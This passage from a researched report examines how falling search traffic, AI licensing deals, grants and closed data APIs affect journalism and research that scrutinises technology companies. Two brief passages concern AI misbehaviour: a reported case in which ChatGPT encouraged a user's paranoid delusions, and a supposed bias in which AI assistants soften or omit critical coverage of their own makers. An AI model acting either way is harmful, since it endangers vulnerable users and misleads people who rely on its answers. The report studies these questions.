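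Chatbots such as ChatGPT give readers even less reason to click, because the answer fills the page and the sources are linked through small citation buttons. Liu cites research in which 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions included a referral, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Google search sent publishers 500 times as many visits as ChatGPT, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). ChatGPT's referrals more than tripled during 2025, but chatbots still accounted for less than 1% of publishers' pageviews.

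### How much search traffic publishers have lost

The most widely quoted figures come from Chartbeat, whose software thousands of news and media sites use to track their readers. Its data for about 2,500 sites, which the Reuters Institute published in January 2026, show that Google search referrals fell by 33% worldwide and 38% in the United States in the year to November 2025. Tobitt also gives the change since May 2023, which is much smaller.

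| Change in Google search referrals | Worldwide | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% | −38% |
| May 2023 to November 2025 | −21% | −22% |
| Implied change, May 2023 to November 2024 | +18% | +26% |

The last row follows from the other two if the comparisons cover the same sites. With worldwide referrals in May 2023 indexed at 100, the November 2025 level was 79. If that was 33% below the level a year earlier, referrals had risen to about 118 by November 2024 before they fell.

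November 2024 was also the month of a US presidential election, when more people than usual were looking for news. A publisher that wants to show how much harm Google has done will prefer November 2024 as the starting point, and Google would presumably prefer May 2023. Neither month is the correct baseline, because the two comparisons measure different things. The annual figure shows a sudden loss of income that a newsroom had to absorb within a year, while the longer comparison better shows how far search traffic has fallen from an ordinary month.

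Later data make the election a less convincing explanation. Chartbeat found that Google search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% from July 2025 to July 2026, twice the previous year's decline, and there was no presidential election in July 2025 to inflate the starting figure. If the previous year's fall was about 20%, these publishers lost roughly half their Google search referrals in two years. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) adds that referrals from Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on phones, were also falling faster.

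Search supplied 12% of North American publishers' pageviews in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). The share fell in nine of the ten regions that Chartbeat tracks and rose only in Africa, from 41% to 46%. Individual publishers describe similar losses. Ziff Davis, a large American company, said its organic Google referrals fell about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

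AI Overviews probably explain only part of this. Liu cites estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb that they appeared on 43% of US searches by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. If a summary cuts clicks by 40%, and the searches that produce summaries would otherwise lead to as many clicks as other searches, this expansion would have cut total clicks by about 12%, less than a third of the 40% fall. The calculation is crude, since the fall covers publishers in other countries as well and the searches that used to lead to news sites may differ from the average. But it suggests that other causes could account for much of the fall, such as changes to Google's rankings or people taking their questions to chatbots instead. People may also want less news. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that direct visits to publishers, which don't pass through a search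 engine, also fell after May 2024.

Small publishers have lost the most. Chartbeat measured the fall in search referrals over two years for sites of different sizes:

- Small sites, with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day, lost 60%.
- Medium sites, with 10,000 to 100,000, lost 47%.
- Large sites, with more than 100,000, lost 22%.

The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports Chartbeat's explanation that large publishers are better known and have invested more in apps, newsletters and other direct routes to readers. Someone who knows *The New York Times* can type in its address, but a reader may first learn of a small investigative site through a search.

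Digital Content Next, a trade association of premium publishers, found smaller losses. In its survey of 19 members covering eight weeks in May and June 2025, the median member's Google search referrals had fallen by 10% from a year earlier. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the range as 1% to 25%. The survey took place before AI Overviews spread to most of the searches where they now appear, and the group's members are mostly well-known brands, so the result doesn't conflict with Chartbeat's. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the UK competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%. That figure presumably reflects the worst cases, and DMG was asking the regulator to act against Google.

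Google disputes that traffic from search has fallen overall. Its head of search, Liz Reid, has said that the total volume of clicks to websites remained "relatively stable". Google also argues that AI Overviews help people find useful pages and encourage them to search more.

Some evidence once supported Google. In August 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that search supplied about 19% of traffic to 565 US and UK news sites, up from 15.5% in January 2019. That figure included Google Discover, which could hide a fall in ordinary search traffic, and newer data suggest the opposite trend. Reid's statement could still be true of the web as a whole if clicks have moved from news publishers to other sites, such as Reddit. Liu cites a study that found more activity in Reddit communities that AI Overviews can cite. Google's critics depend on the company for readers and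 also for the records that could settle the question.

### What the loss costs a newsroom

When search referrals fall, the share of total visits a publisher loses equals the share that came from search multiplied by the percentage fall in referrals. If search supplied 19% of visits and referrals from it fell by 33%, the publisher would lose about 6% of its visits (0.19 × 0.33 = 0.063). If search supplied half of visits and referrals fell by 60%, the publisher would lose 30%.

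The estimated 6% loss is probably a little too high for the average site in Chartbeat's data. The 19% share includes Google Discover, but the 33% fall doesn't, and Discover referrals fell by only 21%. Applying that 21% fall to the whole share gives a loss of 4%, so the actual loss should be between 4% and 6%. Google Search without Discover supplied 8.5% of pageviews worldwide at the start of 2024 and 5.8% by February 2026, according to PPC Land.

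Pageviews can also understate how much traffic search contributes. If a reader arrives from Google and then opens two more stories, Chartbeat counts one pageview from search and two from within the site, but a publisher that loses the search visit loses all three pageviews.

Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* (2026) reports that average weekly pageviews across the company's network fell by about 6% between 2024 and 2025. This is similar to the calculated result, but Chartbeat considers a 6% fall normal after a year with so many elections. It also found that readers were opening more pages within sites and arriving more often through email, apps and private messages.

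Other measures look worse. Similarweb data in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) show that US visits to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. This comparison also starts from the election peak, so it probably exaggerates the underlying decline.

A 30% loss of visits can force a news site to cut its spending on journalists by more than 30%. Suppose a small site has an annual budget of $1 million and earns 80% of it from advertising that rises and falls with visits. A 30% drop in visits costs it $240,000. If it can't easily cut the $400,000 it spends on rent, software and insurance, the whole loss has to come out of the $600,000 it spends on journalists, a 40% cut.

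Large publishers with other income can better withstand a loss of search traffic. Condé Nast's chief executive said that search had dropped from a majority of its visits to 25%, yet the company increased its revenue in 2025 through subscriptions, events and licensing deals, according to PPC Land. Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings* reported that the decline in search traffic hurt digital advertising revenue at People Inc., another large publisher. Some smaller publications had far less other income. The music site *Stereogum* blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell by 90%.

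National newspapers and specialist technology publications do much of the detailed reporting on AI companies. Many of them are large or rely on subscriptions, so their capacity to cover those companies may have suffered less than the averages for small sites suggest. Local papers are more exposed. One might be the only outlet to look closely at a new data center's water contract, but it would have trouble keeping a reporter on the story if it lost 40% of its newsroom budget.

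### Telling lost capacity from retaliation

All these losses can produce a capacity effect. They would be retaliation only if the company cut traffic because of what an outlet published, and critical outlets should then lose more traffic than similar outlets that had not criticized the company.

The losses from AI search don't follow that pattern. The Reuters Institute reported in January 2026 that Google had largely exempted hard news from AI Overviews, and that publishers of weather, TV listings and horoscopes were more likely to have suffered. Advertising data from 1,200 publishers, cited by PPC Land, showed that ad requests fell by 7% on news sites and by 40% to 50% on health and career sites. A company trying to punish investigative reporters would be unlikely to produce these results, though action against a few outlets might not show up in the averages.

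Meta deliberately blocked news in Canada, but it did so in response to a law. The block removed outlets that had never written about Meta from Facebook along with its harshest critics, so no editor could have avoided it by softening a story. The block may have done more to deter governments, because a legislator in another country who wants platforms to pay for news now has to consider that Meta may remove news there too.

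Facebook's feed change is harder to classify. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that Facebook had adjusted its plans in late 2017 so that they would hurt left-leaning sites such as *Mother Jones* more than first intended, because executives worried about the effect on right-leaning ones. Facebook denied intending to affect individual publishers. If the report is right, the company chose which publishers would lose readers, but apparently to avoid trouble with conservatives rather than to punish coverage of Facebook.

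In April 2024, Facebook blocked links to the *Kansas Reflector*, a nonprofit news site, soon after it published a column criticizing Facebook's treatment of posts about climate change. Meta apologized, restored the links and said that a security error unrelated to the criticism had caused the block. The timing was suspicious, though Meta's explanation may well be true, since automated filters make many mistakes. Outsiders cannot check, because Meta controls the records that would show why its filters flagged the site.

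An editor can fear retaliation without proof that it happens, and the traffic figures can't show whether that fear has led any editor to drop a story. Finding out would require comparing how outlets with different levels of dependence covered the same events, much as Beattie and colleagues did with car recalls.

### Stories about the company that writes the answer

AI assistants such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT could also cite critical reporting about their own makers less often than similar reporting about rivals, or describe it more gently. A company could cause this unintentionally, for example by training its model to be cautious about legal accusations and testing that caution most carefully on accusations against itself.

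The traffic research doesn't show whether Google is biased against critical stories about itself. Pew counted clicks, and Liu tracked whether Google cited a site at all, without separating stories about Google from other stories. A lower citation rate for critical stories about Google wouldn't be enough to show bias, because those stories might differ from others in age, length or paywall status.

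A fair test would ask several assistants the same questions about comparable scandals at different AI companies. Suppose Gemini cited critical investigations of Google in 30% of answers and of OpenAI in 45%, while ChatGPT cited those of Google in 40% and of OpenAI in 35%. ChatGPT cited the Google stories more often by 5 points, which may just mean they are better known or easier to find. Gemini cited the OpenAI stories more often by 15 points. The 20-point difference between the two assistants would be a reason to suspect that at least one treats its maker differently, though it couldn't show which.

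The researchers would have to ask each question many times, because the same question can produce different answers and citations. An editor who suspected bias after asking a chatbot one question would have almost no evidence. The researchers would also have to account for licensing deals, since an assistant might cite an outlet more often because the AI company has licensed its work.

### Antitrust cases

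Publishers have asked courts and regulators to limit Google's discretion. Until 2026, a site could keep its work out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search or by giving up the text excerpt under its links. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority cites a 2019 Google experiment in which a change comparable to giving up the excerpt cut traffic to news publishers by 45%.

A publisher that wanted a normal place in Google's search results also had to supply material for Google's AI answers. Some scholars call this a tie, where a company makes its partners accept a second deal to get something they can't do without.

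Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over its AI search summaries in 2025. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on September 30, 2026. The companies had argued that they supplied content in exchange for search traffic. Mehta replied that they had only an expectation of traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). A newsroom that has received steady traffic from Google for years may therefore have no legal claim to keep receiving it.

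Judge Mehta dismissed the antitrust suits that Chegg and Penske brought over Google's AI Overviews. He said he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but thought antitrust law couldn't substitute for legislation, according to *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The ruling doesn't decide whether Google's use of publishers' articles breaks copyright law, and both companies have appealed. The European Commission has been investigating the same practice since December 2025.

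### The right to leave AI Overviews

The CMA went further than the American court, ordering Google in June 2026 to let publishers withhold their work from AI features without a penalty in ordinary search. Google added a setting for this and opened it to all websites worldwide on August 31. Google says using the setting doesn't affect a site's ranking.

Hardly anyone seems to have used the setting that removes a site from Google's AI Overviews but keeps it in ordinary results. Liu studied about 22,000 sites that already block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, assuming their owners would be the most eager to leave AI Overviews. Outsiders can't see whether a site has used the setting, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in ordinary results but no longer appeared as sources in AI Overviews. After a week, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of the blocking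 sites that Liu could check. By mid-November there was still no sign that sites were leaving in large numbers, even among publishers and news sites.

Liu also compared the blocking sites with about 180,000 others on the same results pages. After the change, Google cited the sites that block its own AI training crawler more often, by 1.1 percentage points from a baseline of 43%. That estimate limits the weight of very large sites. Without the limit, the estimate is negative, but removing the ten largest sites makes it small and statistically insignificant. The safest conclusion is that citations of these sites barely changed.

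Blocking a crawler is an imperfect sign that an owner wants to leave. Nearly two-thirds of the sites that block Google's training crawler do so through a one-click option from the internet company Cloudflare, and some of their owners may never have thought about AI Overviews. Eleven weeks is also a short time for a large publisher to make such a decision.

Liu concludes that the tie wasn't what kept most sites in AI Overviews. Publishers may stay even if they are unhappy with the overviews, because when one newspaper opts out, Google can still answer the question using a rival's article. Suppose a story used to get 100 clicks, gets 62 when an AI Overview cites it, and gets 58 when the overview cites another publisher. Each publisher gets more clicks by staying, even if all of them would get close to 100 again by leaving together.

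Publishers can also lose traffic by blocking AI companies' crawlers. PPC Land cites research in which large publishers that blocked them lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human traffic relative to publishers that didn't. The right to opt out therefore does little for a newsroom that has no other way to reach the same readers. Liu suggests that payment terms, attribution or collective bargaining would help publishers more than each site's right to opt out.

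### Finding readers elsewhere

Many publishers are trying to depend less on Google. The Reuters Institute surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries in late 2025, and they expected search traffic to fall by another 43% within three years. They planned to put more effort into original investigations and on-the-ground reporting, and less into the service articles that once did well in search. The share planning more investigations exceeded the share planning fewer by 91 percentage points. If they follow through, the loss of search traffic could push some newsrooms toward work that holds companies to account. But investigations are expensive, and publishers with shrinking budgets may not carry out these plans.

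The same executives named the outside platform where they most wanted to expand. It was YouTube, which Google owns.

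## Grants and licensing payments to news organizations

Technology companies also pay news organizations directly, often where governments are considering making them pay. *Funding Intermediaries* (Papaevangelou, 2024) traces the practice to France, where the government planned a tax on Google to compensate publishers whose work appeared in its search results. Google instead set up a €60 million fund for French publishers' digital projects in 2013. It extended the idea to the rest of Europe in 2015 and worldwide in 2018.

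### Two billion-dollar pledges and a retreat

In October 2020, Google promised publishers $1 billion over three years through Google News Showcase, which pays to license their articles. Facebook promised $1 billion in February 2021. Both companies were facing proposals in several countries to make them pay for news. Together, the pledges equal about 0.3% of the two companies' advertising revenue between 2018 and 2021, for which Papaevangelou cites a figure of $607 billion.

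Facebook began to withdraw from news in 2022. It moved engineers off its news products, declined to renew the licensing agreements for its News tab and laid off many of its news staff, according to the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025). Google pulled back in 2023, when California was considering a bill to make platforms pay publishers. It threatened to remove links to the state's news sites, paused Showcase deals there and later cut its news division. Facebook's payments ended because the company had lost interest in news, so a publisher probably couldn't have kept the money by covering Facebook less critically.

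AI companies have a stronger reason to pay publishers than Facebook did, because they take articles to train models and answer questions. When Facebook blocked news in Australia in 2021, an executive could argue that the company neither took publishers' articles nor asked for them. OpenAI signed many of the early deals, and Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* shows Meta, Microsoft and Amazon following in 2025. Meta, which had stopped paying for news three years earlier, has since agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. Falling search traffic gave publishers another reason to sign.

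### What an AI licensing deal contains

The best-known deal is OpenAI's May 2024 agreement with News Corp. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), the company can show current and archived articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *The Sun* and other titles in its answers and use them to improve its products. News Corp also agreed to share journalistic expertise. OpenAI will reportedly pay more than $250 million over five years in cash and credits, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025).

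A license can cover training, answering questions or both. In training, the developer uses articles to adjust the model and can't easily remove their influence when the license ends. To answer a question, the system can look up an article when it's needed, so the publisher can withhold access once the license ends. Training rights are becoming less common in new deals, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), which draws on a tracker kept by Rob Kelly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 deals by April 2026 across rights holders of all kinds.

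A fixed fee gives the publisher a predictable income, while a usage-based fee rises with how often the AI system uses the publisher's work. Reach, which owns the *Mirror* and the *Express*, has a usage-based deal with Amazon. The AI company controls how often its system picks an article and usually keeps the only complete record of those picks, so usage fees are less objective than they sound. Perplexity, an AI search company, has instead offered publishers a share of its revenue.

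Credits let a newsroom use the AI company's products without paying. They save money if the newsroom would have bought those products anyway, but the newsroom can't use them to pay a reporter's salary. Once the credits run out, the newsroom has to start paying or rebuild its work around another tool.

Publishers also want AI systems to name them and link to their stories. But in 2024, Nieman Lab ran tests and found that ChatGPT was sending users to broken links for at least 10 publications that had deals with OpenAI.

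More recent figures look better for OpenAI's partners. In June 2026, their news pages received an average of 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT, 48% more than the 6.9 for other publishers' pages (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*). OpenAI may have signed the publishers that ChatGPT would have cited most anyway. But publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no comparable advantage on those companies' services.

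Citations in AI answers don't necessarily bring publishers readers. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that publishers with licensing deals initially got noticeably more clicks from AI systems. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, as click-through rates fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

### What the payments are worth to a publisher

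For the largest publishers, AI licensing provides a small share of revenue. The $50 million a year from OpenAI is about 0.5% of News Corp's revenue, which was about $10 billion in the year to June 2024. The Meta deal could bring the total to about 1%. Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, just under 1% of the company's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion.

An executive would miss the money more than these percentages suggest, because the publisher has already paid for the articles and most of the fee is profit. Still, neither publisher would have to close if an AI company stopped paying.

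Funding that makes up a small share of a news company's revenue can still be most of one newsroom's budget. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to fund four new local newsrooms at Axios for three years. The Pittsburgh newsroom was to open with three reporters. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, said that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI" and that Axios planned to keep the newsrooms going if the funding ended, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). Axios as a whole probably doesn't depend on OpenAI, but this is less clear for a reporter in Pittsburgh, whose job depends on the local operation becoming profitable within about three years.

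OpenAI also supports local journalism through a program that gives grants, engineering help and AI credits to papers including *The Philadelphia Inquirer* and *The Seattle Times*, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026).

Many of the older platform grants were small. Google's emergency fund during the pandemic distributed $39.5 million to about 5,600 organizations, an average of roughly $7,000 each. Papaevangelou concludes that news organizations were coming to depend mainly on the platforms' tools and networks, and less on their money, though some struggling outlets would have had to cut staff or close without the money.

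### Where money could reach the coverage

Licensing deals most obviously create pressure when they come up for renewal. News Corp's five-year deal should expire in 2029, and an editor preparing a damaging story about OpenAI that spring would have more to worry about than one publishing it in 2025. Shorter deals need renewing more often. Future (2026), a British publisher of specialist titles, announced on December 3 that it had renewed its agreement with OpenAI.

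Reporters don't usually negotiate these deals or see the money, so pressure would have to reach them through executives and editors. *Le Monde* is an exception, because it shares 25% of its AI licensing revenue with its journalists. This seems fair, since they wrote the articles, but it also gives each of them a small personal stake in the deal.

A contract can make the threat of losing funding explicit. Google's Showcase agreements reportedly let the company end a deal if the publisher joined a legal claim or complaint against it, according to Fanta and Dachwitz's summary of their study of Google's media funding. The reported clause doesn't cover journalism, so a publisher could investigate Google and keep the funding, but might lose it by complaining to a competition regulator about what the investigation found.

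Most deals between AI companies and news publishers are confidential, so readers can't tell how much a newspaper receives or when its contract ends. Publishers negotiate without knowing what their rivals got, and according to Brookings, they often can't see how AI companies use their work. If a contract keeps usage data secret, the newspaper may be unable to report what it learns from that data.

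Joint projects influence coverage more slowly. A journalist who spends months building a product with a company's engineers may come to see their side, which can make the reporting more accurate as well as gentler.

Deals could also shift money toward outlets that AI companies prefer. OpenAI has looked for "high-quality" partners, but CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* points out that nobody outside the company knows how it chooses them. Brookings finds that deals go mainly to publishers with national or global brands, which are also the most able to sue, while local papers get almost nothing. AI companies may therefore care more about whether a newspaper can sue them than whether its coverage is friendly.

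### What studies of funded newsrooms found

The most detailed study of whether this kind of money affects journalists is Fanta and Dachwitz (2020), *Google, the media patron*. They interviewed 14 managers and 11 digital journalists in Germany, and analyzed more than 600 projects Google had funded across Europe. Nobody they interviewed said Google had tried to influence coverage, and people at outlets without Google grants hadn't heard rumors of it. Some interviewees pointed to critical reports about Google that their outlets had published after taking the money.

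Several journalists worried about self-censorship instead. One compared it to the inhibition that stops a dog from biting. Another imagined colleagues thinking, "they gave us so much money and it's a great project", and deciding not to be too critical. Journalists worried less about one-off grants than about annual funding that paid for jobs. Five-year licenses and three-year newsroom grants look more like annual funding.

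These interviews are weak evidence either way. People rarely admit to having softened a story, and the journalists who feared self-censorship mostly described what might happen to others. Fanta and Dachwitz didn't compare articles from funded and unfunded outlets.

Google used its connections with publishers for lobbying. In 2018, while the EU was debating a law that would let publishers charge platforms for using their work, a Google manager emailed a group of publishing managers from its funding program. He warned that the law would harm journalism and suggested that they contact members of the European Parliament. Google also acknowledged supporting a publishers' group that opposed the law, and almost all of the group's listed supporters had received money from Google's fund. Smaller publishers may have had their own reasons to oppose the law, but the funding program gave Google an easy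 way to reach them.

In a larger study, Papaevangelou identified 6,773 organizations in 120 countries that took part in Google or Facebook programs between 2017 and early 2022. The two companies often worked through intermediaries, including 28 journalists' associations. Papaevangelou sensibly warns that funding journalism doesn't guarantee gentle coverage or light regulation, but the study didn't measure coverage, so it can't show that the money has no effect.

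No published study appears to compare how outlets with and without AI deals cover AI companies. A study could track *The Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of OpenAI before and after News Corp's May 2024 deal with the company, alongside its coverage of AI companies that weren't paying News Corp. If the reporting became gentler only on OpenAI, the deal would be a plausible cause. Comparing the *Journal* only with *The New York Times* would be misleading, because the *Times* is suing OpenAI and has its own financial interest in how the public sees the company. There is evidence that newspapers give less coverage to their advertisers' car recalls, which is a reason to run the study but doesn't show that AI deals have a similar effect.

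### Paid critics and selective lawsuits

Outlets do publish damaging stories about companies that pay their owners. In August 2024, three months after News Corp's deal, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT and hadn't released it, even though teachers badly wanted one. A year later, the *Journal* published a long investigation of a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT encouraged his paranoid delusions.

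Journalists have also criticized the deals. *The Atlantic*'s technology editor, Damon Beres, called his own employer's agreement with OpenAI a "devil's bargain", and GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* describes similar criticism by an editor at Vox. Fanta began investigating Google's media funding after a Google-funded fellowship.

These cases show that news organizations can take the money and still criticize the companies paying them. But we can't tell from them how many stories editors dropped, and they involve large newspapers with many sources of income, which we'd expect to resist most strongly.

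Some publishers sue one AI company while licensing their work to another. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, licensed its work to Amazon in 2025 and has sued Perplexity. Having several possible buyers makes a publisher less dependent on any one of them. A lawsuit can also lead to a deal. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement.

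### Payment for work or patronage

Many publishers would object to grouping licensing fees with grants. A writer who sells an article to a magazine isn't accepting a favor, and arguably neither is a newspaper that sells its archive to OpenAI. CJR's *Are Tech Companies Allies or Threats to Press Freedom?* (2026) similarly describes demands for licensing payments as a reflection of fair value for original reporting, though it also warns about AI companies embedding themselves in newsrooms.

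I think the distinction matters most when the publisher can enforce it.

A newspaper can demand payment even from an AI company that dislikes its coverage if courts rule that AI companies need permission to use articles. If they rule that permission is unnecessary, the company can choose whom to pay, and a license becomes harder to distinguish from a grant.

Google's deal to pay Canadian news outlets under the Online News Act gives a rough idea of how such payments affect coverage. An analysis for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, found that the *Toronto Star* and the *National Post* vilified "tech giants" in their coverage of the deal. The legally required payments evidently didn't make the papers much friendlier to Google. But the papers also promoted the law that benefited them, so their hostility to the companies was at least partly self-interested.

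### Newsrooms that refuse the industry's money

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for journalists to spend several months covering AI at established newsrooms, and has supported reporting at Bloomberg, *Time* and The Verge. It doesn't accept corporate contributions from organizations directly involved in developing and deploying frontier AI, and it doesn't currently accept personal donations from their employees. The rule appears in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, which Tarbell owns. The ban on employees' donations matters more as AI companies' shares make their staff rich. The rule as quoted doesn't mention former employees, or money that current employees give through a pooled fund.

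Refusing this money removes one conflict of interest but leaves Tarbell dependent on other donors. In late 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the story's author. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) notes that Tarbell's funders include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI and was mentioned in the story. OpenAI objected to the funding, not the accuracy of the reporting, but readers would reasonably want to know about the connection.

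Donors can have ties to the industry as well. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose largest donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's top executives. Transformer disclosed its funding from Coefficient in the same article that described those ties.

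## How researchers lost access to platform data

A platform's data is harder to replace than a technology company's donation to a newsroom. Only Facebook, for example, has full records of what it shows people, so researchers who want to know how often it shows false claims about vaccines have few other sources. For about a decade, several platforms let researchers collect large amounts of data for free. Most of that access ended between 2018 and 2024, and researchers have since tried to replace it with formal applications, court cases and data they collect themselves.

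### What a research API provides

Without an API, a political scientist studying how members of parliament talk about climate change on Twitter would have to open hundreds of profiles and copy out the posts. With one, a short program sends Twitter a list of accounts, keywords and dates, and gets back the matching posts with their times, authors and numbers of likes. The researcher can run the same program for another country, or leave it running throughout an election.

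Companies designed most APIs for other businesses, which could use YouTube's, for example, to upload videos automatically. Research was an incidental benefit, as Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues point out in *Post-Post-API Age* (2025). Twitter, however, designed its Academic API for researchers and gave them access to the full archive of past posts. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested the API on a wide variety of search terms and found that it returned almost complete sets of posts. The API left out posts that Twitter or their authors had already removed, so anyone studying material likely to disappear had to collect it quickly.

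Twitter had become the default source for social media research by 2016. *How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016) attributed this to its convenient API, since Twitter was neither the most popular network nor an especially good source of data. Researchers even called the field "Twitter studies", according to *So Long Twitter, and Thanks for All the Tweets* (Bastos, 2026). They also built tools that needed a constant supply of posts, such as Botometer, an Indiana University program for detecting automated accounts, which Elon Musk cited when arguing about the number of bots on Twitter.

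### How the free APIs closed

Facebook restricted its main API in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz built by a university researcher, so Facebook had a real privacy reason to be warier of academics. But the new restrictions left researchers no way to collect Facebook data systematically without violating the company's terms at the time. The communication scholar Deen Freelon used the term "post-API age" for the period that followed.

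Facebook still offered some access through CrowdTangle, its tool for viewing public posts from larger pages and groups. It also gave academics data through a partnership called Social Science One. According to Mimizuka and colleagues, that data was less useful than the researchers had expected, and half of it later turned out to be missing because of production errors.

Twitter announced the end of free access to its data in February 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company, which he renamed X that July. The new prices were $100 a month for 10,000 posts and $5,000 a month for a million. Enterprise access started at $42,000 a month. Collecting 10 million posts, which a researcher could previously do for free, would take ten months on the $5,000 plan and cost $50,000.

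X (formerly Twitter) charged researchers the same prices as businesses, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). That suggests the company mainly wanted revenue. Social media posts had also become more valuable as training data for language models, so platforms had a new reason to stop giving them away. Reddit restricted its free API soon after Twitter did.

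Meta closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. The company went ahead despite open letters from civil society groups, questions from the European Commission and an appeal from US lawmakers of both parties, as Iyer (2024) recounts in *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*.

### What the closures did to research

The broadest measure comes from *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024), which searched eight databases for studies that used Twitter data and found 33,306 published between 2006 and 2024. According to a summary of the paper, the number of studies grew about 25% a year through 2022, stagnated in 2023 and fell 13% in 2024.

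If the number of studies had kept growing by 25% a year after 2022, there would have been 156 in 2024 for every 100 in 2022. Instead, the number stayed flat in 2023 and fell 13% in 2024, to about 87, which is 44% fewer than if the growth had continued. That probably overstates the loss, because no field grows by 25% a year indefinitely, and some researchers may have been losing interest in Twitter anyway. But Murtfeldt and colleagues point out that much of the research published in 2024 probably used data collected before the API closed, so the count may fall further.

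Many of these studies used Twitter posts to learn about something other than the company, such as how people respond to a crisis. The number of Twitter-based studies fell by 13%, but scrutiny of the company could have fallen by more or less than that.

In 2023, 167 affected researchers answered a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society. More than 100 projects, including Botometer, had stopped, paused or moved to other platforms, according to CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023). *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) summarizes a conference talk that put the share of projects stalled, cancelled or moved at about 60%. Researchers who had lost the most were presumably more likely to respond, so the share among all Twitter researchers could well be lower. Both figures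 also include projects that weren't completely lost because they moved to another platform, such as Reddit.

The European Commission notes that posts containing disinformation or hate speech often disappear within weeks, so a team that regains access a year later can't recover the posts that disappeared in the meantime.

The evidence on CrowdTangle is thinner. The coalition surveyed CrowdTangle users in May 2024, before the tool closed, and got 36 responses from 34 organizations. Of those, 32 expected the closure to hinder their work. This shows how much they valued the tool, but nobody seems to have later counted the projects that ended.

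### Access by application

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Content Library, which has stricter eligibility rules and excludes commercial news organizations. Academics have to apply for each project, and their universities may spend weeks or months negotiating a legal agreement with Meta. Successful applicants work inside a secure online environment that limits what they can download. Brian, a pseudonymous US-based information scientist interviewed by Mimizuka and colleagues, said that the limits on how much data he could get at a time made the library "virtually useless" for his kind of work.

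Mimizuka and colleagues also surveyed researchers about their applications to several platforms and received 180 responses. Many applicants were still waiting for an answer.

| Program | Applied | Accepted | Denied | No outcome reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

Access to a platform's API doesn't guarantee reliable data. A European researcher asked TikTok's API for all of one politician's videos from a single month and got 10, although the politician's profile showed 12. When the researcher repeated the request, the API returned 9.

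Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe a more systematic test in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. They ran fake accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and recorded everything the platforms sent to those accounts. They then requested the same posts through the research APIs. Meta only shares posts from accounts with enough followers, and on Instagram this rule alone excluded 49% of the posts the fake accounts had received. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

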